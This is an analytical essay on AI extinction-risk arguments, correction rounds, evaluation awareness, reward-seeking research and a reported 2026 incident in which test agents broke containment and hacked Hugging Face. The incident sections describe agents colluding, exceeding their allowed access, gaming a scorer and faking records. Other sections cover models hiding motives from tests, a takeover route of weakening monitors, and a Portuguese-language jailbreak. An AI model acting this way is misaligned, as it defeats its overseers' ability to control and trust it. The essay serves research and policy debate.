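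The five steps don't fully support the claim in the book's title. They show that safety after the point depends on an extrapolation, but not whether the extrapolation is likely to fail. MIRI's researchers expect it to fail because developers grow AI systems through training without understanding their inner workings, and because many of the relevant problems don't appear in systems weak enough to be safe. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in, but the five steps alone don't establish that figure.

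### Whether there is a single point

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book in Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier disputes the first step. She takes the danger seriously but thinks the conclusion depends on a fast takeoff that the book barely defends. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years between the two.

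Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, makes a similar complaint in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He thinks the book assumes a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence without saying so. In his view, it also treats AI assistants as either too weak to help much with alignment or too dangerous to use, and leaves out those in between.

Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that speed has nothing to do with how many tries people get. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid so late that engineers have time for only one attempt to deflect it. The engineers know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is relevant, but it doesn't give them a second attempt. People may learn something useful from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, Harms writes, but they don't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

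Clara Collier answered that she had overstated the book's view of takeoff, but that its story still needs a radical break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the story, an AI thinks for sixteen hours and produces a workable plan to escape. A defender of the book replied that earlier versions of the AI had probably had the same thoughts and had lacked only the ability to act on them.

Collier argues more convincingly that no particular level of intelligence is enough for an AI to take over the world, because success also depends on the obstacles it faces. Biologists have told her that the engineered organisms in takeover stories would require many slow, real-world experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI outperforms human experts but still cannot overthrow everyone, and what happens in that range depends on how people respond, with help from other AI systems.

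That makes the first step less clear-cut but doesn't remove it. If AI gains control gradually, through thousands of systems that run power grids, companies and armies, there is still a last date on which people could take control back, and they may not be able to tell when it passes. A gradual shift gives them more partial failures to learn from but no obvious moment to stop. Harms thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

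### Whether plotting comes before power

The second and third steps depend on the dangerous motive staying hidden until the AI could act on it successfully, which is not guaranteed. Individual humans can plot against other people without being able to defeat all of them, and the same could be true of an AI. If AI systems start plotting long before they could win, researchers can study the plotting while it is clumsy and try out remedies. If they start only after they have surpassed people at everything, people will by then have had extremely capable assistants for a while.

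A third ability, hiding, complicates this. An AI may learn to hide at some level between the one at which it starts working against its developers and the one at which it could win. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts working against them at a time horizon of 10 hours, hides reliably at 40, and could win at 640. Researchers can then study the problem for two doublings, but see no sign of it for the next four. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the problem is visible for 14 months and then hidden for 28. If it doubles every two months, those periods are 4 and 8 months.

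The period after observed misbehaviour declines is the worrying one. Developers who saw misbehaviour rise would apply remedies and then see it fall, whether the remedies had worked or the models had become better at hiding it. Slower progress gives developers longer to study misbehaviour while it is visible, but it also lengthens the period in which they might wrongly believe they have fixed it.

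An AI might expose itself sooner by attempting a risky escape. If it expects its developers to replace it within months, it may prefer a 10 per cent chance of escape to waiting, and people would learn a great deal from a failed attempt. Bostrom anticipated this too. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals might not mind being replaced. It might even malfunction on purpose in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust the next design more.

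### Faults that people have fixed

Gradualists can point to faults that developers have successfully fixed. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist after failing to break up the journalist's marriage. By the time of Collier's review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and overt hostility of that kind was extremely rare. More recently, OpenAI found that the long-running model had evaded its network restrictions while in use, so the company retrained it and monitored it more closely.

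Harms doesn't accept that these repairs solve alignment even for today's models, which have since praised Hitler, fed users' delusions and quietly disabled software tests. Collier criticizes the book for citing the fault without mentioning the repair, but she also doubts that methods that worked on a 2023 chatbot will work on much more capable and independent systems.

Some fixes cover fewer cases than they first seemed to. In the discussion under Harms's essay, the defender who answered Collier quoted an example from the book. In late 2022, companies began training chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around this training more easily by asking in Portuguese. The models still had the knowledge, and the training had suppressed it mainly for the kinds of requests the developers had anticipated.

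A system that rarely fails is also not necessarily safe. If one in ten million of those 700 million users met a hostile chatbot each week, that would be 70 people, which a company can tolerate. Repairs of this kind make failures less frequent but don't limit how bad the worst one can be. That is good enough while the worst failure is an insult or a deleted file. For an AI that could stop people from correcting it, even one failure might be too many. Such an AI might also take millions of actions a day, so even a very low failure rate could produce one.

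Commercial pressure can make a developer's record of fixing faults look better than it is. A developer might notice a fault but spend little on it until it starts to annoy customers. By then the company cannot afford to withdraw the model while researchers look for the cause, so it applies a patch that makes the fault rarer and harder to see. Then it trains a larger model, and the cycle repeats. The company would record each patch as a successful repair.

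### Counting rounds of correction

Counting rounds of correction clarifies much of the debate over whether people get one chance or many to make AI safe. In each round, people notice a fault, work out its cause, change the training or the controls, and check that the change keeps working in use. An extremely fast takeoff leaves no time for any rounds, while gradual growth allows some, but possibly not enough.

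A simple model shows what the count is worth:

chance of safety = (1 − (1 − q)^n)^m × g

Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of serious faults that appear in time, and q is the chance that one round fixes a given fault. The last factor, g, is the chance that everything still holds once the AI could defeat attempts to correct it, including against faults that never appeared. The model treats the faults as independent, which is generous, since a badly run laboratory would probably miss several at once.

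Suppose there are five such faults, and each four-month round has an even chance of fixing any given fault. The table uses the lead times from the earlier example, in which AI's time horizon grows from 8 hours to 160.

| Doubling time | Lead time | Complete rounds | Chance of fixing all five faults | Chance of safety if g is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30 months | 7 | 96% | 77% |
| 4 months | 17 months | 4 | 72% | 58% |
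| 4 months at first, then 20% shorter each time | 12 months | 3 | 51% | 41% |
| 2 months | 9 months | 2 | 24% | 19% |

All of these inputs are invented, but the pattern is informative. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to two cuts the number of rounds from seven to two and the chance of safety by three quarters.

The effect of speed depends heavily on q, the chance that a round fixes a given fault. If q is 90 per cent, two rounds fix all five faults 95 per cent of the time, and slowing down adds little. If q is 10 per cent, even seven rounds fix all five only 4 per cent of the time. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and his most optimistic critics can both treat speed as secondary. Speed matters most to people who think alignment is hard but expect to learn something from each attempt.

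The table also makes gradual growth look better than it is, because it assumes that all five faults are visible from the start, when faults in fact change as models improve. A fault that first appears two doublings before the danger level gets three complete rounds of correction at a seven-month doubling time, but only one at a two-month doubling time. The faults most relevant to the dangerous system are probably the last to appear, so they get the least correction.

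This problem arises even if AI gains influence smoothly for decades, with no sharp boundary and no critical try. If a repair takes four months and time horizons double every seven months, the repair goes into models with horizons about 1.5 times as long as those of the model where the fault was found. If horizons double every two months, they are four times as long. If harm grows with ability, the damage done before each repair also grows.

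Help from earlier models could shorten the rounds. A trustworthy AI as good as a human researcher could look for faults, test repairs and monitor its successor. Collier argues that because AI will keep improving until superintelligence arrives, the world will probably look quite different by then, and she thinks this affects the prospects for alignment. But the help has to come after such assistants exist and before superintelligence does. If that period lasts three years, researchers can learn which assistants to trust and for what, but if it lasts only three months, they have to rely on the assistants' work almost as soon as they get it.

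### Whether behaviour in tests carries over

All of these rounds depend on tests that show how a model would behave elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes those tests less reliable. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Early evidence that models can deceive their evaluators came from models that did it badly. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and calculated, incompetently, when to lie to its evaluators to improve its chance of release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview that September. The Anthropic model had a hidden purpose because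 researchers gave it one, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often it arises unprompted.

A more recent account describes a model that had been through heavy reinforcement learning but not yet its alignment training. Given almost any prompt, the model reasoned at length about the real purpose of the exercise, including what its makers would want it to think they wanted. A reader could find support in that reasoning for nearly any view of the model's motives.

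A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model would misbehave seriously in use, and their test catches 90 per cent of such models. A clean result lowers the chance to 2.4 per cent. Now suppose that a bad model detects the test 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 18 per cent of bad models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 17 per cent.

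Ten different tests would bring the figure down to about 3 per cent if the model's chances of recognising each one were independent. If the model recognises all ten by the same clue, the other nine add nothing. More testing therefore helps only if the tests differ in the clues that reveal them as tests.

A bad test result is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better when it doesn't. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. But a developer that acts only on proof of danger will see less of it as models get better at spotting tests, and may mistake its absence for a sign of safety.

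Suspicion might also make models behave better, since a model that can never rule out a test has a reason to behave well in real work too. But a real opportunity to take over would come with evidence that is hard to fake, such as control of real money and machines that respond as they should. The better a model is at judging its situation, the less likely it is to mistake such an opportunity for a test, and this is the case where its behavior matters most.

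### Models that learn to please their grader

In reinforcement learning, a person or program called the grader scores what a model does. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a simple agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looks the same as seeking the coin until someone moves the coin.

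Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that ordinary tests of language models fail for the same reason. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to do the task and one that aims for a high score behave the same way. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

The researchers wrote artificial documents describing a grader whose preferences conflict with those of users or developers. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents that implied different preferences, then compared how the two copies did the same task. Suppose one copy has learned that the grader likes short answers and users like long ones, and the other has learned the reverse. Both are following the grader if the first writes briefly and the second at length,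 and both are following the users if they do the opposite. If they write alike, neither belief made a difference.

Because the belief comes from training, the prompt doesn't have to mention the grader. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said the method could help measure other traits, such as flattery or secret loyalties, where a model's awareness of its situation would otherwise distort the result. The method also detects motives that never appear in a model's written reasoning, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without stating it.

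*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader on several tasks. Late versions broke promises to be honest when they believed that the grader valued finishing the task more than honesty. To check their method, the researchers also tested models they had trained to exploit flaws in scoring, and these became much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader.

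The result bears directly on the fourth condition because the motive changed within one run. Someone who correctly found an early version fairly loyal to users would have been wrong about the later ones, even without a takeover or a jump in ability.

The result also supports the gradualists. The tendency grew over the run, and researchers could measure it in mild form, on tasks where the worst outcome was a broken promise. This looks much more like the visible early stage that Collier expects than like Bostrom's sudden turn. The versions they tested lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives to the models it releases, so the result doesn't show how strong the tendency is in those models.

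The finding is more troubling for the plan to have AI do alignment research. People can check a computer program by running it, but they often have to judge a safety argument by whether it convinces them. An assistant that seeks its grader's approval would produce convincing arguments, but these might be correct only where the grader could spot an error. Such an assistant could approve a dangerous successor without being hostile to anyone.

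The method may also become less effective with use. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether it works partly because no developer yet uses it in training, so models have had no reason to distrust the documents they learn from. MIRI has the same worry about any technique that developers use to reject models with dangerous thoughts, since it may make those thoughts harder to detect. Developers can protect a test by keeping it out of training, but a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to train on the tests its model fails.

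### What slower progress would leave

Slow progress would address much of the worry. Developers could correct their systems more times, and they would apply each fix to a system closer to the one that had shown the fault. Faults that appear late would get more attention. People could spend years with AI assistants at about human level before having to trust anything stronger, and researchers would have time to replace tests that models had learned to recognise.

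People would have to extrapolate from weaker systems no matter how fast or slowly capabilities grew. If they ever build an AI that can defeat attempts to correct it, they will have to trust it based on evidence from systems that could not. In the formula, unlimited rounds bring the first factor close to 1 but do not change g. Concealment would also remain a problem, because a model that hides its motives can hide them for ten years as well as for ten months, unless somebody uses the time to find a way to detect them.

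Time can raise g only if people spend it on the right things. Better methods of looking inside models could reveal dangerous motives that don't show in behaviour. A tested theory of how motives change as models grow would make the last step less of a guess. Governments and companies could also delay the point itself by refusing to hand over powers that they couldn't take back. Someone who expects such work to succeed has good reason to want a slower pace. MIRI expects it to fail with anything like present methods, so it wants governments to halt development altogether.

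## What the Hugging Face incident shows about warning shots

Many of those who trust evidence more than argument expect a warning shot to persuade people to slow AI down or prepare for it. A warning shot is a real incident that publicly shows a danger by causing, or nearly causing, harm that people can recover from. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and many observers decided that this was the warning shot.

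An incident is useful as a warning only if people notice it, are still able to respond afterward, and understand what caused it, and if it prompts those with the power to act to do so. A company might never detect a break-in by its own AI, or might blame a human hacker, and in either case nobody would learn anything about AI.

### The dispute before 2026

Researchers had argued for years about whether such an incident would ever happen. Pessimists expected weak systems to cause only minor accidents, which people would treat as ordinary product faults, like a self-driving car crash. More capable systems could deliberately do serious but limited harm, though the reasoning behind Bostrom's treacherous turn suggests that they would hold back until they could win. Accidents would then stay too small to alarm anyone until one was too large to recover from. Some pessimists added that even several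 years of worsening accidents might not help, because companies and governments would fail to agree on what to do.

Gradualists expected many visible failures. If ability rises over years, in many systems from several companies, some will probably act too early or misjudge their chances. Brooks gave an optimistic version of this forecast when he predicted a succession of annoying and belligerent machines.

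Both sides were mostly thinking of an AI with a long-term goal to protect. The agents in July were trying to pass a test that would end within days, so they had little to gain from waiting.

### What the agents did

Most of what the public knows comes from two documents published on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had been running the hacking test ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each one copy of a model working on one task. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

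Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. In its own trials, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They got out of their test environment, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

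Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting their answers.

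Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one agent refused, according to the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that a few considered telling a human, but none did. About 7 per cent of the records that investigators examined contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small trials, meant to deceive the scorer, not people.

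Luck helped limit the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR identified as main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, though they suspect an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, before OpenAI had noticed the attack.

Understanding the incident was difficult even with unusual access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, most of them far too long to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and could not rule out that one of the two models under investigation had misled them about itself or the other. The investigators found out about the faked entries on the fifth day, so they would have missed them if OpenAI had kept to its original plan for a two-day visit.

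### From the first signs to the Senate

The response went through the four stages described earlier: noticing the sign, agreeing on what it meant, deciding what to do, and putting a remedy in place. The dates up to 25 July come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
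| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace unusual activity to agents in a hacking test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who was behind it |
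| 19–20 July | After a further alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model |
| 3 August | Members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 12–13 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress |
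| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |

Noticing the problem was the slowest step within OpenAI. About eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the alert on 19 July. Staff saw several pieces of the problem, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize that agents were communicating on a large scale. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

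Hindsight makes those signals look clearer than they were. Every leading model sometimes cheats in training, and a company that stopped work each time would get little done. Resuming tests after the discovery of 5 July is harder to excuse, because agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests two days later. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

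OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first observation and the attack, and on 5 July it showed that it could take a compromised service offline within a day. So the third condition for waiting safely, that lead time exceeds response time, held for this attack, but the fifth condition failed because people did not act on what they saw.

The agents went from running their first command on Hugging Face's servers to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's next alert came eight days after the attack started. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI. Monitoring staff have little chance of stopping an attack this fast unless they have already acted on earlier signs.

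Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test, informed Hugging Face within a day and stopped the research model within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", according to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay calls this strange, since Altman had long known the arguments that predicted something like it. His reaction is good evidence for one claim of the experiment-first stance, that an event can move people whom years of argument have not, but it doesn't show that such an event will come early enough.

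Outsiders were slower, with the independent report appearing 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. It appeared only because OpenAI had invited the investigators in, which no law required. Senators from both parties were still demanding information in September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on 30 September, where senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

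Calls for a slowdown from within the industry came before the training delays and draft laws of later that autumn. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the United States government to prepare the means for one. In September, Amodei gave the incident as a reason to slow down. He warned that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

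If time horizons kept growing at METR's recent rates, they at least doubled between the first observation in May and the Senate hearing, and may have grown 2.7-fold. The agents the senators were asking about were already well behind the best ones by then.

### A fault caught early, or the last clear warning

Gradualists can fairly say that events in July went much as they had predicted. A serious fault appeared in agents that did limited damage, and people then studied it in detail. OpenAI also found that the fault had grown during training, when somebody could have measured it. Over part of one training run behind the research model, agents probed systems they were not supposed to touch more often, and serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer that tracked these behaviours during training would get a warning before any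 attack.

Investigators could follow the agents' motives because the agents wrote their reasoning frankly. Beth Barnes of METR credited OpenAI for this in remarks reproduced in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI has a policy of not penalising models for reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, since penalties could teach them to hide their intentions.

The same essay concludes that incidents like this will give people "a few extra chances", because people start to pay attention once a problem happens, but that a real superintelligence probably won't give any. It also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from how little harm the attack did. A mild cough may be the first symptom of a cancer, and a patient who knows how the disease progresses has no reason to find the cough reassuring. The comparison works only if agents are becoming more capable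 without becoming better aligned. There is strong evidence that they are becoming more capable, but on alignment this incident shows only that training made one model less aligned.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much darker conclusion in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, she wrote, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

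In the route Cotra has in mind, agents first keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group comes to control the development of later models. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models too. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

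"More than half" is only an impression. Nobody knows how hard the later steps are, and each one gives people another chance to notice. In the discussion under Cotra's essay, one reader listed routes to a takeover, from nuclear weapons to engineered diseases, and thought most of them would be out of reach in six months. Cotra's forecast covers only the start of a slower process.

Her argument that this may be the last clear warning is stronger. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool a scorer. But their methods for faking records also altered the records that human investigators later read. Agents trying to fool people could have used the same methods from the start. Cotra also fears that companies will patch the visible symptoms and leave the cause in place. If she is right about February, people had about nine months from the first observation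 in May, and four of those months had passed by the Senate hearing.

### Old news, or a broken fence

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from early August, argues that very little about the incident was new and that people had ignored similar earlier incidents. Three of these had little effect on policymakers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that Mythos had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

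The essay attributes the different reaction in July to a good story and to who told it. The companies themselves stressed that the incident mattered, whereas the details of the Mexican case came from little-known security firms. If this explanation is right, the effect of a warning shot depends as much on publicity as on evidence.

That account explains the reaction better than it describes the incident. In most earlier cases, a person chose the target and AI did the work. Nobody asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and no earlier case involved hundreds of agents cooperating against their developer's wishes. The essay came out three weeks before METR's report, so its author could not have known how many agents there were or what they were trying to do.

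Some people who heard about the attack still dismissed it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects objections its writer received from readers in late July. Some called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models had only copied science fiction from their training data. A stunt seems unlikely, since the company stopped training a model and faced a lawsuit and a Senate inquiry. The other objections concern why the agents acted as they did, which matters for finding a remedy but doesn't change the fact that they broke in.

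A more technical view is that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and that the incident reveals little about whether alignment works. OpenAI describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and it stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards in its products. When it later gave models the instructions and software that its customers get, they tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. In remarks quoted in the Astral Codex Ten essay, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said he suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, in which case their behaviour could not show that such training fails.

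Shlegeris's caution holds up fairly well. METR later established that OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but OpenAI redacted some information about how it trained the model. GPT-5.6 Sol supports his caution less, since it is a public product and some of its copies took part.

The broader claim, that this was only a failure of containment, is less convincing. Agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds took part anyway, and better containment would have stopped them without making them less willing to take part. The setting was also less unusual than OpenAI suggests. After the July announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found three less serious cases in which its models had escaped and hacked outsiders, and Meta soon reported another. A fault that appears mainly in research settings still matters, because developers run their newest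 and most capable models there first, often without the safeguards that customers get.

### How far one case can settle the dispute

The incident refutes the strongest form of the pessimists' argument, that nothing between a trivial accident and a catastrophe would ever happen. It is much weaker evidence about how many more warnings people will get. Suppose somebody had thought a public warning shot by now was 90 per cent likely if failures surface gradually and 30 per cent likely if dangerous systems hide. If they had given the two views even odds, the incident should raise their confidence in the gradual view to 75 per cent. But Cotra's view, in which clumsy agents are caught and later ones are not, predicts a visible incident about as well as the gradual view does, so the Hugging Face attack gives almost no reason to prefer either of those two views.

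The public also sees an unrepresentative sample of AI failures. OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving since May, and outsiders learned of it only because the agents attacked another company, which noticed. Anthropic found its three cases only when it went looking. There were evidently more failures to learn from than outsiders had supposed, which favours the gradualists, but they stayed private until one of them harmed another company. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, the company would have decided how much to disclose.

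Some of the most useful evidence may come from the week after the attack. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Some of them were running on a different internal model, related to the company's next product. Gaining that control is close to the first step on Cotra's route, and a careful study could show whether the agents tried to keep a hidden foothold or just kept cheating on their tests. OpenAI's report describes these events briefly. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, a limit set by OpenAI.

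## When it is rational to wait and learn

OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July looks worse now than it did then, because we now know what the agents did four days later. To judge any decision to wait fairly, we have to consider what people could have known at the time: the downsides of a precaution, how bad and how likely the harm might be, and the chance of learning more before it was too late. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, when some of them looked at the timing of building on wild land.

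### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that its owner could develop now or leave wild, when nobody yet knew how much it would be worth in either state. Development was permanent, but an owner who left the land wild could still build on it later.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument with two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. An owner who preserves it finds out the true values at the start of the second period and then picks the better use. The extra value of being able to choose after learning is

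option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

Here D is the land's value in the second period if developed, W is its value if left wild, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the expected value for an owner who learns before choosing, and the second is the expected value for an owner who fixes a plan today using averages. The first term is never smaller than the second.

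Suppose developed land will be worth 50, and wild land is equally likely to be worth 20 or 60. Wild land is worth 40 on average, so an owner who decides today will choose to develop and expect 50. An owner who waits to learn its value will develop if wild land is worth 20 and preserve it if it is worth 60, for an average of 55. The option value is therefore 5, and waiting pays if it costs the owner less than 5 in income from the first period. This holds even for an owner who is indifferent to risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

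The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that delay has option value only if there is an opportunity to learn, in addition to uncertainty and irreversibility. A pause in AI development would have no option value if nobody studied anything during it, however dangerous the technology. Even if people learned a great deal, the drawbacks of the pause could outweigh the value of what they learned. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that people tend to confuse: the value of learning while land stays wild and the net value of keeping it wild.

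### Which act cannot be undone

People who want to slow AI down see building it as the irreversible act. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get them back. OpenAI could not recall even the training technique that its long-running model had posted. The extreme case would be an AI able to defeat attempts to correct it. A developer who waits a year can still build such a system, but may be unable to undo building it, so the option value lies in waiting.

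Opponents of regulation can make the same argument about restrictions. The OECD points out that policy costs can also be irreversible, because money spent on specialised equipment is hard to recover. The threat of a rule may be enough to stop useful work. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a court case or law threatened to widen product liability. The loss was irreversible for patients who needed the missing devices. A country that halts its own AI research might also permanently lose its lead.

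Supporters and opponents of a pause both have a case because "irreversible" is a loose word. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. The size of the permanent loss is what matters. A one-year pause would permanently deprive the world of a year of AI's benefits, including some lives saved, but it would leave the benefits of later years intact, while permanent loss of control over AI would take those as well.

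That comparison favours caution, but not equally at every stage. A developer can delete a model that it has trained and tested in a sealed system, although the July attack showed that such a system may not in fact be sealed. It can withdraw a model that it rents out, but it cannot undo the harm already done. Once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. Option value is therefore a strong reason to delay the steps that are hardest to reverse, but a much weaker reason to halt research on models that people can still switch off. By the same reasoning, regulators need better evidence for a ban with no end date than for one that lapses after six months.

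### A small model of waiting

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. A precaution taken now costs c = 10. A catastrophe would cost L = 1,000, and its probability is p = 5 per cent if nobody does anything. If the danger is real, a warning arrives in time with probability q, and people then take the same precaution at the same price. If no warning arrives in time, the catastrophe happens. So

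cost of acting now = c

expected cost of waiting = p × (q × c + (1 − q) × L)

With q at 100 per cent, waiting costs only 0.5 on average, a twentieth of the price of acting now, because 95 times in 100 there was nothing to prevent. This is the experiment-first stance at its most attractive. With q at 90 per cent, waiting costs about 5.5 and is still the better choice. With q at 50 per cent it costs about 25. The two choices cost the same when

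q = (L − c/p) / (L − c) = (1,000 − 200) / (1,000 − 10)

which is about 81 per cent. Somebody who thinks a timely warning is likely, but only three times in four, should pay for the precaution now.

Fast gains change the answer by lowering q, even if they make a catastrophe no worse and no more likely to be on the way. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a recognisable warning appears, and that responding to it takes between 6 and 18 months, with every length equally likely. The table applies these assumptions to the lead times calculated earlier for a rise in AI's time horizon from 8 hours to 160.

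| Doubling time | Lead time | Chance of a response in time (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30 months | 95% | 3.0 | Wait |
| 4 months | 17 months | 87% | 6.9 | Wait |
| 4 months at first, then 20% shorter each time | 12 months | 48% | 26.5 | Act now |
| 2 months | 9 months | 24% | 38.2 | Act now |

Whether it is rational to wait depends on whether the lead time is above or below about 16 months. METR's trends for models released since 2023 and since 2024 give lead times on opposite sides of that threshold. At least with these inputs, the better policy therefore depends on which trend is used, even though both come from the same data set.

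In this model, seeking evidence is valuable because each percentage point added to q lowers the expected cost of waiting by about half a unit. If fast gains put q at 48 per cent, better tests and reporting that raised it to 90 per cent would lower that expected cost to about 5.5 units. Watching closely would then be better than acting now, as long as the extra tests and reports cost less than about 4.5 units.

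### What happens when the assumptions change

The model's most important simplification is its assumption that the early precaution works. People who act before they understand the danger may choose the wrong remedy. Suppose the precaution has only an even chance of preventing the catastrophe, but people who took it can still respond to a later warning. Waiting is then the better choice once q exceeds about 61 per cent, down from the original 81. The argument from remedies therefore considerably strengthens the case for the experiment-first stance.

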